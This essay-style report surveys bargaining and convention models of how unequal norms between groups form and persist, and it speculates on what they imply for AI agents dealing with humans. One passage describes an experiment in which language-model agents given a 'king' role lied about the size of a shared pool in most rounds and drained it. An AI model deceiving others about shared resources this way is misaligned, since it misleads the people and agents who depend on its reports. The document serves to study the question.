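In the contract game, fewer members of one group have to depart from the current contract to move the other group to terms it prefers than to terms it dislikes. If departures are random and the groups are the same size, the 70/30 contract therefore ends most easily when members of the upper group offer equality by mistake. Bowles and Naidu find it implausible that unequal institutions end this way. In their version of the game, agents depart only towards terms that would benefit their own group.

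In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) model departures from the best reply as partly deliberate. An agent departs by proposing the terms its own group prefers with probability ε, and by proposing the terms the other group prefers with probability ε^ι. If ι is 1, both departures are equally likely, as in the standard model. The higher ι is, the less often agents act against their group's interest. Agents still decide independently, so the model covers scattered defiance but not organised resistance.

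Suppose an upper group of 100 faces a lower group of 120. If departures from the norm are random, the 70/30 contract ends once 38 members of the upper group offer equal terms, while equality ends once 51 members of the lower group offer to take 30. Equality is therefore harder to end, and a larger lower group makes it harder still. If departures are fully deliberate, ending the 70/30 contract requires 71 members of the lower group to reject it at about the same time, while 63 members of the upper group are enough to end equality, so the unequal contract is now the stochastically stable one.

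The lower group does not have to be much larger for this to happen. For these payoffs, Hwang and colleagues' formula implies that the 70/30 contract is stable in the long run if the lower group is more than about 7% larger than the upper one and ι is above 5/3. A contract that paid 60 and 20 would waste a fifth of the resource, but it would still be stochastically stable under fully deliberate departures if the lower group were about 31% larger.

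Because of chance, a larger lower group takes longer to overturn the norm, even if its members are just as willing to act. Suppose each member independently rejects the 70/30 contract with a probability of 10% in any period. In a group of 12, at least eight must reject it in the same period to change the upper group's best reply, which would happen about once in 290,000 periods. In a group of 24, at least 15 must reject it, which would happen about once in 1.9 billion periods. A large group is less likely than a small one to stray far from its average, just as 24 coin tosses are less likely than 12 to come out two-thirds heads.

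Laboratory evidence supports the assumption that people depart from norms selectively. Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which 2.25% of subjects departed from the best reply when it was also their preferred option, and 20.85% did so when it was not. In the model, those rates correspond to an ι of about 2.4, above the 5/3 needed in the example. The comparison is rough because the long-run results assume that departures are rare, and a 20% rate is too high to fit that assumption.

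Deliberate departures from a norm can also favour equality. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* reports experiments in which people tended to depart in ways that served their own interest, and their departures also depended on the payoffs. When agents in its theoretical model behave this way, the long-run norm is the egalitarian bargain, which gives both sides equal gains. The long-run norm therefore depends on how strongly people are deterred by what they could lose by departing, as well as on whom the departure would benefit.

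The 7% figure applies only when agents have to agree on the same terms and get nothing otherwise. In the Nash demand game, a smaller group still has an advantage, but with demands of 30, 50 and 70 the lower group must be more than 40% larger than the other before the unequal norm becomes the stable one. *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2010) shows that random and deliberate departures select the same long-run outcome in this game. This is because the group that gains can already start a change with the fewest departures, as the table above shows.

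Hwang and colleagues use the end of English serfdom to illustrate the effect of relative group size. The Black Death of 1349 killed up to half the population in some areas, which made peasants less numerous relative to lords. Over the next century, most feudal obligations disappeared without a law abolishing them. The manor of Holywell-cum-Needingworth recorded 191 individual refusals to perform labour services between 1353 and 1403, compared with 21 between 1288 and 1339.

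This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that scarce workers could bargain for better terms. Hwang and colleagues reply that serfdom declined mostly a generation after the plague, when real wages were falling, and that scarcity alone would not explain why so many customs changed together. But peasants also refused far more often than before, and in the model more frequent refusals have the same effect as a reduction in the lower group's size. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from smaller numbers and how much from more frequent refusals.

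In the published version, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024) apply the theory to wages and find that a convention of low pay, set by employers with market power, can survive workers' scattered attempts to reject it.

### What carries over to AI agents

The researchers built these models to describe people, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. The most obvious difference is speed. Axtell and colleagues write that a million interactions per agent is "not realizable" in human societies. At one interaction a day, it would take about 2,700 years. Software agents that bargained once a minute would reach a million in just under two years, and the 1,000 periods in the earlier example of broken ergodicity would take them less than 17 hours. A norm that would outlast any human society might therefore end within the working life of an AI system, if nothing else differed.

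Longer memories could cancel that advantage. In the untagged model, increasing the memory from 13 opponents to 18 made the wait roughly ten times longer. If that rate continued, remembering about 16 more opponents would offset the whole gain from bargaining once a minute instead of once a day. The agents in Chen's experiment had logs of about thirty dealings, and longer logs are easy to store. But only the part of the log that affects an agent's decisions counts as memory in the model's sense, so an agent that reads only its five latest dealings has a short memory, however long its log is.

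An unequal norm would also last longer if agents made fewer errors, and in the model a settled 70/30 norm would never end if they made none. Differences in how two copies of a language model word their offers do not unsettle the norm if both copies always make the demand that their records favour. But language models' errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over the possible demands. If models tend to ask for half when they are unsure, agents in the lower group would do so more often than random error implies, and the 70/30 norm is most vulnerable to that error.

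The models also treat departures from the norm as independent. Copies of one language model share their training, so an update could lead all of them to change their demands at once. If every light agent began asking for half, a dark agent with a memory of 13 would moderate its demand after four meetings with light ones. Waiting times based on independent errors would then be far too long. If the copies instead shared a habit of deferring, none would be likely to depart, and the estimated times would be far too short. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) makes the related but broader objection that the theory can give unrealistic results where agents can act as coalitions.

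The idea of deliberate departures from the norm is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent instructed to maximise its own payoff has no reason to give up a deal so that others with its tag may do better later, though it might if its instructions or training led it to act for a group. In that case, the size of the disadvantaged group would matter most where agents must agree on identical terms before they can work together, such as a shared contract or a common procedure for dividing tasks. Operators can enlarge a group by running more copies. If they added many agents with the disadvantaged tag, scattered refusals would be less likely to reach the share needed to overturn the norm at any one time.

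Bowles and Naidu find a similar effect when people cannot easily move between classes. Barriers to moving up keep the poorer class large, and its size helps the unequal contract survive. For an AI agent, the barrier may be complete. A person can sometimes acquire the education or property that marks the upper class, but an agent tagged with the name of its model family cannot change families by itself.

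## Which group ends up with less: numbers, learning speed and power

In the model of Hwang and colleagues, a large disadvantaged group has more trouble ending an unequal norm than a small one. But while a norm is still forming, a small group is often more likely to end up with less, even if its members are as able as everyone else and nobody is biased against them. This is because its members learn about the large group sooner than the large group learns about them, and learning faster can be a disadvantage in bargaining.

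### From species to social groups

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that when two species trade benefits, as when ants protect aphids in return for food, the more slowly evolving species could end up with the larger share. Biologists have often assumed that evolving quickly is an advantage, as it is for a prey species that becomes fast enough to escape its predators. They call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

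A fast-evolving species adapts to whatever its partner is doing now. If the partner gives little, the fast species may do best by accepting little, and it adapts to do so before the partner has changed. The partner then faces no pressure to give more. Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied in a negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point with two drivers heading straight for each other. If one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve.

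*Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, by the philosopher Justin Bruner, applies the idea to social groups. In its model, the groups differ only in size, and successful strategies spread within each group. Members of the small group often meet the large group, so their demands on it strongly affect their earnings, and those demands change quickly. Members of the large group rarely meet the small one, so their demands on it change slowly. Under some payoffs, the group that learns more slowly about the other, often the majority, tends to end up with the larger share. Bruner calls the resulting disadvantage the cultural Red King effect.

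### Ten humans among ninety agents

Applying Bruner's model to a mix of humans and AI agents is an inference. Suppose 10 humans and 90 agents meet in random pairs. Everyone has 99 possible partners, so a human meets an agent in 91% of meetings (90 of 99), while an agent meets a human in 10% (10 of 99). To collect 20 memories of the other group, a human needs about 22 meetings and an agent needs about 198.

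Suppose humans and agents can each demand 40, 50 or 60 out of 100, and all start by choosing at random. Against random partners, demanding 40 always earns 40, demanding 50 earns 33.3 on average, and demanding 60 earns 20. After eleven meetings, a human has dealt with about ten agents and has good reason to ask for 40. A typical agent has met only one human by then. When it meets more, most of them already ask for 40, so it learns to ask humans for 60, and a human who then asks it for 50 gets nothing.

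If members of each group split equally with one another, a human now averages about 41 over all meetings and an agent about 51. Compared with equal division in every meeting, each human loses about 9 and each agent gains only about 1, because ninety agents share what ten humans lose. Although agents benefit little from this norm, no agent would gain by asking humans for less.

The example assumes that everyone learns only from their own meetings. Bruner found no such effect when individuals responded in every round to the average behaviour of the whole other group. Both groups then adapt at the same rate, whatever their sizes.

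### Payoffs that favour the slower or the faster learner

O'Connor tested the idea in *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017), using the bargaining model of Axtell and colleagues with one group making up as much as 90% of the population. Agents began with no memories and chose their first demands at random. In the main tests they made no errors, so every run settled permanently on one norm between the groups.

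Which group gained depended on the size of the Low demand. The table rescales O'Connor's demands to a total resource of 100 and shows each demand's average payoff against partners who choose at random.

| Low / Medium / High | Low earns | Medium earns | High earns | Group that gains from the size difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 50 / 90 | 10 | 33.3 | 30 | Minority, slightly |
| 20 / 50 / 80 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | Minority, slightly |
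| 30 / 50 / 70 | 30 | 33.3 | 23.3 | Majority |
| 40 / 50 / 60 | 40 | 33.3 | 20 | Majority, more strongly |
| 45 / 50 / 55 | 45 | 33.3 | 18.3 | Majority, most strongly |

In the last three rows, Low earns more than High at the start, so minority members are more likely to learn to demand less, and the majority then learns to demand more. In the first two rows, High earns more at the start, so minority members are more likely to learn to demand High, and the majority then learns to demand less. This reversal is called the cultural Red Queen effect. By this reasoning, the switch should happen when the Low demand is 25, because Low and High then both earn 25.

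The two effects differ in strength. With 45/50/55, O'Connor found settings at which the majority was almost certain to end up demanding High. With 20/50/80, equal division was always the most common outcome, so the minority gained little from learning faster. Even in the 30/50/70 game, a 90% majority ended up demanding High in only about 20% of runs. Differences in group size alone therefore seem more likely to produce mild inequality than severe inequality.

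Risk aversion can turn the minority's advantage into a disadvantage. A risk-averse agent prefers a safe amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. O'Connor modeled this by valuing an amount *x*, out of a resource of 10, at 3 ln(*x* + 1). If partners are equally likely to demand 2, 5 or 8, demanding 8 (High) earns 2.7 on average and demanding 2 (Low) earns 2. But the average value is about 3.3 for Low and 2.2 for High, so a fast learner is now more likely to settle on Low. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets are more risk averse, which would make the effect worse for poor minorities.

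The same concern could apply to people who bargain with AI agents. Someone who needs a deal to pay the rent may prefer a safe 40, while an agent instructed to maximise its average payoff would ignore the risk. Both groups in O'Connor's simulations had the same attitude to risk, so the results do not cover this case directly.

Hostile first meetings also hurt the minority. In another version, agents who had never met the other group demanded High with some probability and otherwise chose at random. As O'Connor raised that probability in the 30/50/70 game, the share of runs in which a 90% majority ended up demanding High rose from 20% to about 85%. Both groups opened in the same way, but minority members met High demands sooner and gave way first.

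### Costly conflict and opening moves

The cost of failed bargaining also affects which group ends up with less. In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, Amadae and Watts (2022) simulated 200 agents in two groups playing the hawk-dove game. Two doves split a resource worth 10, while a hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks split both the resource and the cost of a fight, *C*. Eventually one group plays hawk and the other plays dove.

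Suppose that the resource is worth 10 and half of all opening moves are hawk. If a fight costs 50, two hawks that meet lose 20 each. Playing hawk then averages −5 and playing dove averages 2.5, so the minority quickly learns to play dove and the majority comes to dominate. If a fight costs only 12.5, playing hawk averages about 4.4 and playing dove still averages 2.5, so the minority quickly learns to play hawk and comes to dominate. In the simulations, the two groups did equally well when the cost was 20, twice the value of the resource. The majority did better when the cost was higher than that, and the minority did better when it was lower.

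Different opening moves could overturn this pattern. The majority usually won when everyone opened as a hawk, except at the lowest cost of conflict, and the minority usually won when everyone opened as a dove, except at the highest. In another test, agents assumed their opponent was equally likely to play hawk or dove and opened with the best reply, which at high costs meant they all opened as doves. Minority members learned to exploit this first, so high costs now mostly favoured them.

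Amadae and Watts also found that either group did better if it opened more aggressively, and that the majority tended to gain most if both groups became more aggressive by the same amount. Developers can use training and instructions to shape how AI agents open a negotiation, so a firm habit of opening with high demands might matter more than the number of agents.

### A test with people

For *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) ran 14 sessions with eight people each, 112 in all. They randomly assigned six people per session to the majority and two to the minority. People bargained only with members of the other group, so over 100 rounds minority members played every round, while majority members played about 33 each. In each round, a player could choose 4 or 6 out of 10. Nobody learned that there were groups, so group loyalty and prejudice could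 not play a role. Participants received $7 plus their average earnings from five randomly chosen rounds.

In the first 20 rounds, the rates at which the two groups chose 4 differed by only 2 percentage points. In the last 20, minority members chose 4 in 69% of their decisions and majority members in 50%. In this game, that gap means the minority player earned about $0.38 less than the majority player in an average meeting.

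The sessions varied widely. The minority chose 4 more often than the majority in nine of the fourteen. One session came close to a full norm, with the minority choosing 4 every time in the last 20 rounds and the majority only 8% of the time. In another, the majority chose 4 far more often than the minority. This spread is not surprising, since the majority came out ahead in only 65% of runs in a simulation with the same group sizes.

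The average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the test had a power of only 0.58, so it would miss a real effect of this size about 42% of the time. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive. They also left out the option of an equal split, because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to fairness. The experiment therefore supports the idea that meeting the other group more often can put people at a disadvantage, but it does not show that this would happen if they could choose an equal split. Participants saw no tags, so the experiment did not test whether they would apply a norm to a labelled group.

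### Fixed weights and memory files

A group can also be slow to change because its members remember more past dealings. In the 30/50/70 game, an agent abandons equal division once more than 40% of the demands it remembers are High. That takes three High demands if it remembers five opponents, but twenty-one if it remembers fifty. Peyton Young proved that in the long run, the group with shorter memories gets the worse deal. If demands can be finely divided and both sides get nothing when bargaining fails, a group that remembers 10 dealings and one that remembers 30 would split the total about 25 to 75.

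If memory length also varies within a group, the member with the shortest memory determines the group's long-run position. The economist Edoardo Gallo found a similar effect for social networks. Groups whose members had fewer connections, and so heard about fewer deals, did worse in his model and, on average, in an experiment with people.

Any implication for AI agents is an inference. A deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed until its developer updates them, but the model can still adapt by reading a memory file of past dealings included in its input. It can therefore be the slower or the faster learner, depending on how its operator sets up its memory.

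Without a memory file, the model cannot learn from its previous partners, so people have to adapt to it. That helps the model only if its fixed behaviour is demanding. If it always asks for 70, a person does best by asking for 30. If it always asks for half, the person should ask for half, and if it always accepts 30, the person can learn to take 70. Fixed weights therefore preserve whatever bargaining habits the model learned in training, including a habit of giving in.

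If each of the ninety agents instead keeps its own file, it gathers experience of humans slowly, because only about one in ten of its meetings is with a human. But a few entries can still strongly influence a language model, as the logs in Chen's experiment did. An agent that relies heavily on its entries about its first two or three human partners could change its demands sooner than the humans do.

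A shared file changes the comparison more. When all 100 participants meet in pairs, about nine of the 50 pairs match a human with an agent. The agents' shared file therefore gains about nine records of humans per round, while each human gains less than one record of an agent. The agents could collect 20 records of humans in just over two rounds, while a person would need about 22 rounds to collect 20 records of agents.

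Sharing a record of their dealings with humans could at first make agents learn faster than people and so, under some payoffs, make them the side that gives way. Once the record is long, agents would be slower to change their behaviour, because a few unusual humans would hardly affect it. This would favour the agents if people learned only from their own dealings. People could offset some of that advantage by sharing their own records of what agents accept.

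### Power as a better fallback

Differences in power can favour one group even if both are the same size and learn from equally long records. In bargaining models, having more power usually means having a better disagreement payoff, which is what a party gets if no deal is reached. LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* gives the example of an established academic collaborating with a graduate student. The academic loses little if the collaboration falls through, but the student's career may depend on it.

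Suppose the players can demand 30, 50 or 70, and one of them gets 20 instead of nothing if they fail to agree. The table shows how many of the opponents that player remembers must have behaved in a new way before it changes its own demand.

| What the player is used to | New behaviour by opponents | Player's new demand | Share needed with no fallback | Share needed with a fallback of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
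| Equal division | They demand 70 | 30 | More than 40% | More than 67% |
| Equal division | They demand 30 | 70 | More than 71% | More than 60% |
| Taking 70 | They demand 50 | 50 | More than 29% | More than 40% |

For example, suppose a share *h* of opponents demand 70 and the rest demand 50. A player with a fallback of 20 who asks for 50 earns 50(1 − *h*) + 20*h* on average, which is less than the safe 30 only when *h* exceeds two-thirds. A player with a fallback is therefore slower to give way and quicker to take advantage of others who do.

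Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, gave everyone in one group a better disagreement payoff. That group became more likely to end up demanding High, and larger differences in power increased its advantage. It could still lose in some runs because of early chance events.

John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem gives a rough idea of how much a fallback is worth. It selects the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their fallbacks, which are what they get if they fail to agree. With 100 to divide and fallbacks of 20 and 0, each player gains 40, so they end up with 60 and 40. Young proved that populations playing the demand game reach Nash's solution in the long run.

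A few powerful members can help their whole group. In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) simulated two groups of equal size in which only some members had better fallbacks. Even one powerful member made it more likely that everyone in its group would gain from the norm that emerged, because opponents who met that member learned to expect more High demands from anyone with the same tag.

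In the earlier example of a light agent with a memory of 20, two extra High demands were enough to make it settle for 30. If one dark agent in ten always demanded High, the light agent would face about that many. In LaCroix and O'Connor's simulations, a powerful individual could also get less because the norm had gone against its group.

If this carries over to AI agents, an operator with many alternative suppliers could improve the terms for every agent that displays the same model name as its own agents. A person with good alternatives could still get the worse deal if agents had learned to expect humans to give way. But giving a whole group better alternatives is one possible remedy for an unequal norm.

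Advantages can also build on each other. In another model that O'Connor describes, a group that gains from one norm then has a better disagreement payoff (what it gets if bargaining fails) when it bargains over something new. One group always ended up with a lasting advantage, and a group that started with more power was very likely to keep it.

### Disadvantage across two categories

An agent can belong to more than one disadvantaged group. In *The emergence of intersectional disadvantage*, O'Connor, Bright and Bruner (2018) modelled agents with two social identities, such as race and gender. Agents who belonged to both a minority and a less powerful group could expect significantly lower payoffs from bargaining.

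AI agents can carry several tags at once. Suppose that, in a population of 100, 20 agents run on an uncommon model and 20 carry a label showing that their operator has no other supplier. If the two tags are independent, about four agents have both. If partners treat that combination as a separate group, those four meet someone outside it in 96 of 99 meetings, while an outsider meets one of them in only 4 of 99. The four therefore get 24 times as much experience with outsiders as outsiders get with them, compared with nine times for the ten humans among ninety agents. They would also start with a worse fallback. If partners respond to each tag separately, the combination has no learning effect of its own.

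### Language models with unequal powers

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of the same language model shared a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Borah assigned them roles with unequal power, so the hierarchy did not emerge from their interactions. Power came from moving last and, in some versions, from having the right to take more, rather than from a better fallback.

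In the equal version, all four agents chose at once and could take up to $30 each. Whatever they left in the pool doubled before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. An agent scored one point for every $3 it took, plus a quarter of the dollars left in the pool. Taking $3 therefore gave an agent 1 point but lowered every agent's score, including its own, by 0.75. This gave each agent a reason to take more in the current round, even though taking less helped keep the pool going.

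In the unequal versions, three agents chose first and a dominant agent saw their choices before making its own. A "boss" had the same $30 limit as the others, while a "king" could take everything left. In a final version, the king also told the others how much was in the pool and could lie about it.

Borah tested eleven models, all older than the leading models of late 2026, and ran each version five times. Compared with the equal version, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds fell by 34.5% on average with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Across six of the models, kings misreported the size of the pool in 94% of rounds, usually by understating it.

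The dominant agents often took more than the others, but they also tended to destroy the resource everyone depended on. With GPT-5, for example, the group's total score fell from 925 in the equal version to 185 with a king. Under a 70/30 norm, by contrast, the groups divide the whole resource and the upper group ends up better off.

The role names do not seem to explain the behaviour. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names for two models, and the results hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini still exhausted the pool in about one round, while copies of GPT-4o still sustained it for all twelve, even though one of them had the right to take everything. When the king could also lie, the GPT-4o copies sustained the pool in only 60% of runs.

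## Who meets whom and who sees the label

Most of the bargaining models so far pair agents at random and let them read every tag correctly, but deployed agents often work under other conditions. A purchasing agent may deal with the same few suppliers every day, drop one that offers poor terms, check a stranger's ratings, or have no way to tell which model the stranger runs on. Each of these affects how easily a 70/30 norm forms and how long it lasts.

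### A few fixed neighbours

A light agent that asks for half has little influence when agents meet at random. It has far more when agents deal only with a few fixed neighbours, for example when every agent has three neighbours of the other colour and replies to their latest demands.

Suppose one light agent asks for half by mistake under a 70/30 norm. Each of its three dark neighbours now faces demands of 30, 30 and 50. Asking for 70 would earn each of them 140 in total, while asking for 50 would earn 150, so all three switch to 50. If they do so before the light agent corrects its mistake, asking for half becomes its best reply, and equal division can persist among these four agents. A single mistake is less disruptive under equal division. If one dark agent demands 70, each of its light neighbours faces demands of 70, 50 and 50, and still earns more by asking for 50 than for 30 (100 in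 total rather than 90).

This calculation depends on the number of neighbours but not on the size of the population. With two or four neighbours instead of three, the two norms are equally easy to disturb.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied how neighbourhoods affect games in which players gain by coordinating. In a large population with random matching, history largely determines what players do. If they interact only with a few neighbours, the outcome may instead depend on learning and occasional experiments, which favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the one that a player loses more by abandoning alone.

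A standard test of risk dominance compares two equilibria by multiplying, for each one, what each side would lose by switching alone to its part in the other. At equal division, a dark agent that switches to 70 loses 50 and a light agent that switches to 30 loses 20, so the product is 1,000. Under the 70/30 norm, a dark agent that switches to 50 loses 20 and a light agent that does so loses 30, so the product is 600. Equal division has the larger product and is therefore risk-dominant. This is a reason to expect small neighbourhoods to favour it, though Ellison did not study bargaining between tagged groups.

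In Alexander and Skyrms's examples, far fewer agents are needed to start a shift to equal division on a grid than in a randomly mixed population. In a randomly mixed population of 10,000 that has settled into demands of four and six dimes, 1,334 of the agents demanding six would have to try five at the same time to tip everyone towards equal division. On the grid, Alexander and Skyrms started with no agents demanding five dimes and let agents occasionally try it. As soon as a few neighbours did so together, equal division spread until it had taken over.

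However, agents on the grid copied equal dividers because the mixture of agents demanding four and six earned less. Under a 70/30 norm between tagged groups, a dark agent that gets 70 from every light neighbour has no reason to copy one that gets 50. Small neighbourhoods therefore threaten the norm when agents respond to their neighbours' demands, but much less when they copy whoever earns most.

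Experiments with people confirm that the pattern of contacts matters, though neither of the two described here used tags. In *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998), people repeatedly played a three-player game with two equilibria, one that paid more and one that was risk-dominant. Fixed groups quickly settled on the higher-paying equilibrium, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, the size of the neighbourhood around the circle made no difference in the long run.

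### Triangles and chessboards

Whether an agent's neighbours deal with each other also affects how often equal division wins. In *Evolution of Equity Norms in Small-World Networks*, Santos, Poza and colleagues (2012) placed 100 untagged agents in networks where each had eight neighbours on average. In ring-shaped networks, where many of an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, equal division won in almost every run. In random networks it won only about half the time, and the other runs stayed fractious. When equal division did win, it spread faster in the random networks, because fewer tightly knit groups resisted it.

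Much of this is explained by triangles, groups of three agents who all deal with one another. A triangle cannot keep up a pattern in which one partner in each pair demands 70 and the other 30, because at least two of the three agents would have to make the same demand. It can keep up equal division, because if one agent starts to demand 70, the other two still succeed with each other by asking for half.

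This protection disappears between two tagged groups. Every meeting between the groups pairs a dark agent with a light one, so no three agents can all meet one another across colours. Any loop of such meetings alternates between the colours, so all the dark agents in it can demand 70 while all the light ones accept 30. A tightly knit neighbourhood can therefore help each colour divide equally within itself and still leave a 70/30 norm between them.

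The pattern of contacts can produce unequal roles even without tags. In *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity* (Weisbuch, 2018), untagged agents on a square grid learned from their own rewards. When each agent had four neighbours, some regions settled into a chessboard of High and Low demands, where each High demander got 70 from every neighbour. With eight neighbours, a chessboard would put each High demander next to four others and cut its average to 35. Stripes formed instead, and High demanders averaged 52.5.

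These unequal regions appeared only when agents stuck closely to choices that had brought high rewards before. In Weisbuch's model, forgetting old rewards faster affected the pattern in the same way as choosing more randomly. A moderate amount of either led everyone to divide equally, and a large amount left the agents with no settled preference. Once the population had reached equal division, it stayed there even when choices became less random again.

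### Local hierarchies

Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011) put the tagged class model on a grid in *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*. They scattered 50 agents of each colour over 100 cells, let each agent bargain only with its eight neighbours, and ran the model 10,000 times. About 81% of runs ended in one of the outcomes already known from random mixing, including a unified elite above a divided underclass. In about 8% more, the random placement had cut some agents off from others of their colour or from the other colour, and the isolated clusters settled on different norms.

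In many of the remaining runs, agents formed communities with many contacts among members and few with outsiders. One community of light agents might divide equally while the next stayed fractious. Agents on the border dealt with both and kept changing their demands, so neither norm spread past them. Sparse contacts between communities can therefore keep a local norm in place, whether or not it is fair.

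These runs do not show whether the grid makes unequal norms more common, because the agents replied only to the most frequent demand in memory, and that rule had already produced more unequal norms under random mixing.

Weisbuch also tried tags on the grid. When agents started with no preference, black agents dominated orange ones in some regions and orange agents dominated black ones in others. One colour dominated almost everywhere only when its agents began with a preference for High and the other colour's agents with a preference for Low. So when neighbours are fixed, a tag can help an agent in one region and harm an identical agent in another. The two groups' overall averages might then be equal, and a test that compared only those averages would miss the inequality.

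### Leaving unfair partners

Homophily is the tendency to deal mostly with one's own group. *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science* (Rubin and O'Connor, 2018) models academics who divide the credit for joint work. On fixed networks, the level of homophily did not change how often an unequal norm arose. Each agent learned separately what to demand from its own group and from the other group, so extra contacts within its own group taught it nothing about outsiders.

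Small groups still tended to do worse, because their members had more partners in the other group rather than because of learning speed. Suppose ten majority members and five minority members share ten links, so that each majority member has one partner in the other group and each minority member has two. Everyone starts by demanding 40, 50 or 60 at random. For an agent with one partner, the three demands are equally likely to be the best reply. An agent with two partners needs one demand that suits both, and 40 is best in five of the nine possible combinations, while 60 is best in only one. If the possible demands are instead 10, 50 and 90, demanding 50 is best in five of the nine combinations, so the minority's extra partners push both groups towards equality.

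Rubin and O'Connor then held the norm constant and let agents choose their partners. In partnerships across groups, majority members got 60 and minority members got 40. Partners from the same group got 50 each. Each agent could have only a limited number of partners. Either partner could end a link, but both had to agree to a new one.

At first agents accepted anyone, since some payoff is better than none. Once minority members had used all their links, they replaced majority partners with partners from their own group whenever they could. The majority members they dropped then linked with each other. In the simulations, at least 95% of links reliably ended up within groups, provided the minority was large enough to fill its links internally. In a population of AI agents, those with a rare tag might be too few to do this.

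Partner choice protects the disadvantaged group, because hardly anyone stays in a partnership where they get 40. It also separates the groups, and Rubin and O'Connor warn that science may lose useful combinations of ideas as a result.

The protection also depends on how well agents do within their own group. In the class state, light agents do no better with each other than with dark agents, so they would gain nothing by dealing only with each other.

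Minority agents may also stay with majority partners because the groups produce more together. If a mixed partnership produces 120 instead of 100, a 40% share gives the minority member 48, which is less than the 50 minority members get from each other. If it produces 140, the same share is 56, so minority members prefer majority partners, who get 84. With a 30% share, a mixed partnership must produce more than about 167 before minority members prefer it. A subsidy for mixed partnerships can therefore bring the groups together while keeping the unequal norm in use, with most of the extra money going to the group that was already ahead.

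Sometimes the better-off group excludes the other. If two of its members produce 180 together and a mixed pair produces 130, each member gets 90 from working within the group but only 78 from a mixed partnership, even with 60% of the credit. Members of the other group would get 52 from a mixed partnership and 50 from working with each other, so they would like to collaborate across groups but can't find willing partners.

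In the last version, demands and partnerships changed together, and the groups separated only partly. Fair partnerships across groups tended to survive, while unfair ones broke up. An agent that lost all its partners in the other group had no new experience to learn from, so it kept its old demand for 60 but had no chance to make it. A newcomer with no partners would accept such an agent and face that demand. So when agents can choose their partners freely, a low level of open discrimination is weak evidence that the norm has gone.

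### Reputations and credit

Agents that share ratings can refuse to help those who have behaved badly, but the effect on groups depends on how observers judge behaviour. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) simulated 45 majority and 5 minority agents that learned by Q-learning. In each interaction, one agent could give up 1 unit of reward so that another gained 10. Each agent had a public reputation, either good or bad, and agents could take both reputation and group into account.

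The fairest results came with rules such as stern judging, which gives a donor a good reputation for helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation for doing the opposite. When observers judged everyone this way, agents learned to cooperate and the two groups earned similar amounts. Smit and Santos then kept stern judging within groups but used a simpler rule between groups, under which helping is always good and refusing is always bad. Some populations still became cooperative and fair, but often only the majority received the benefits of cooperation.

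One possible reason is that the simpler rule punishes justified refusals. A minority agent that refuses a majority agent with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation itself. The rule is the same for both groups, but it applies to 92% of a minority agent's meetings (45 of 49 possible partners) and only 10% of a majority agent's.

Detailed records of individuals could work differently, though Smit and Santos didn't test this. If dark agents can see that a particular light agent always asks for half, their best reply is to ask for 50, whatever that agent's tag. The light agent can then escape a 70/30 norm on its own, but only after a series of failed deals has established its reputation. A dark agent known to always demand 70 gains in the same way, so individual records reward stubbornness in both groups.

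Observers can also create inequality by how they assign credit. *Signaling and Discrimination in Collaborative Projects* analyses partners whose credit for joint work depends on the public's judgement. Even when the partners are alike, a small bias can often upset equal credit. The arrangements that withstand small biases give unequal credit based on identities that have no bearing on payoffs. Rubin and O'Connor cite evidence from economics, where papers list authors alphabetically, that coauthoring lowers women's chances of tenure but not men's. The effect is smaller when women's coauthors are also women. Partners who divide everything fairly may therefore still have a reason to separate.

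### Labels that agents can misread, fake or change

A discriminatory norm works only if agents can recognise each other's labels. Lee's language-model agents, for example, trusted their own group more than others only when they could see the labels. O'Connor reports that in a model by Popa and colleagues, unfairness became less likely to evolve as group membership became more ambiguous.

Misreading tags can undermine a 70/30 norm that favours dark agents over light ones. Suppose two equally large groups follow the norm, divide equally within themselves, and misread 10% of tags. A dark agent that demands 70 from a partner that looks light succeeds only if the partner is light and recognises it as dark. This happens 81% of the time, so the agent earns 56.7 on average. Asking for half would fail only if the partner were also dark and had mistaken the agent for light, so the agent would earn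 49.5 on average. If agents misread 20% of tags, demanding 70 earns 44.8 and asking for half earns 48. Dark agents do better by asking for half once agents misread more than one tag in six.

If agents can change their tags freely, the unequal norm is not stable. Under this norm, dark agents average 60 over all their meetings and light agents average 40, so a light agent would gain from any disguise that reduced its payoff by less than 20 per meeting. As more light agents adopted the dark tag, it would stop distinguishing the two groups. O'Connor notes that Popa and colleagues also found the opposite incentive among powerful groups, which gain by adopting tags that set them apart. In a related model by Bright and colleagues, powerful groups learned to attend to markers that were clear and hard to change.

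An AI agent can easily change the name it reports for itself, but not a cryptographic credential that proves who runs it. Such credentials prevent impersonation, so operators have good reasons to want them. If the models carry over to AI agents, these credentials would also be a better basis for a discriminatory norm than self-reported names.

### Learning from everyone or from one's own group

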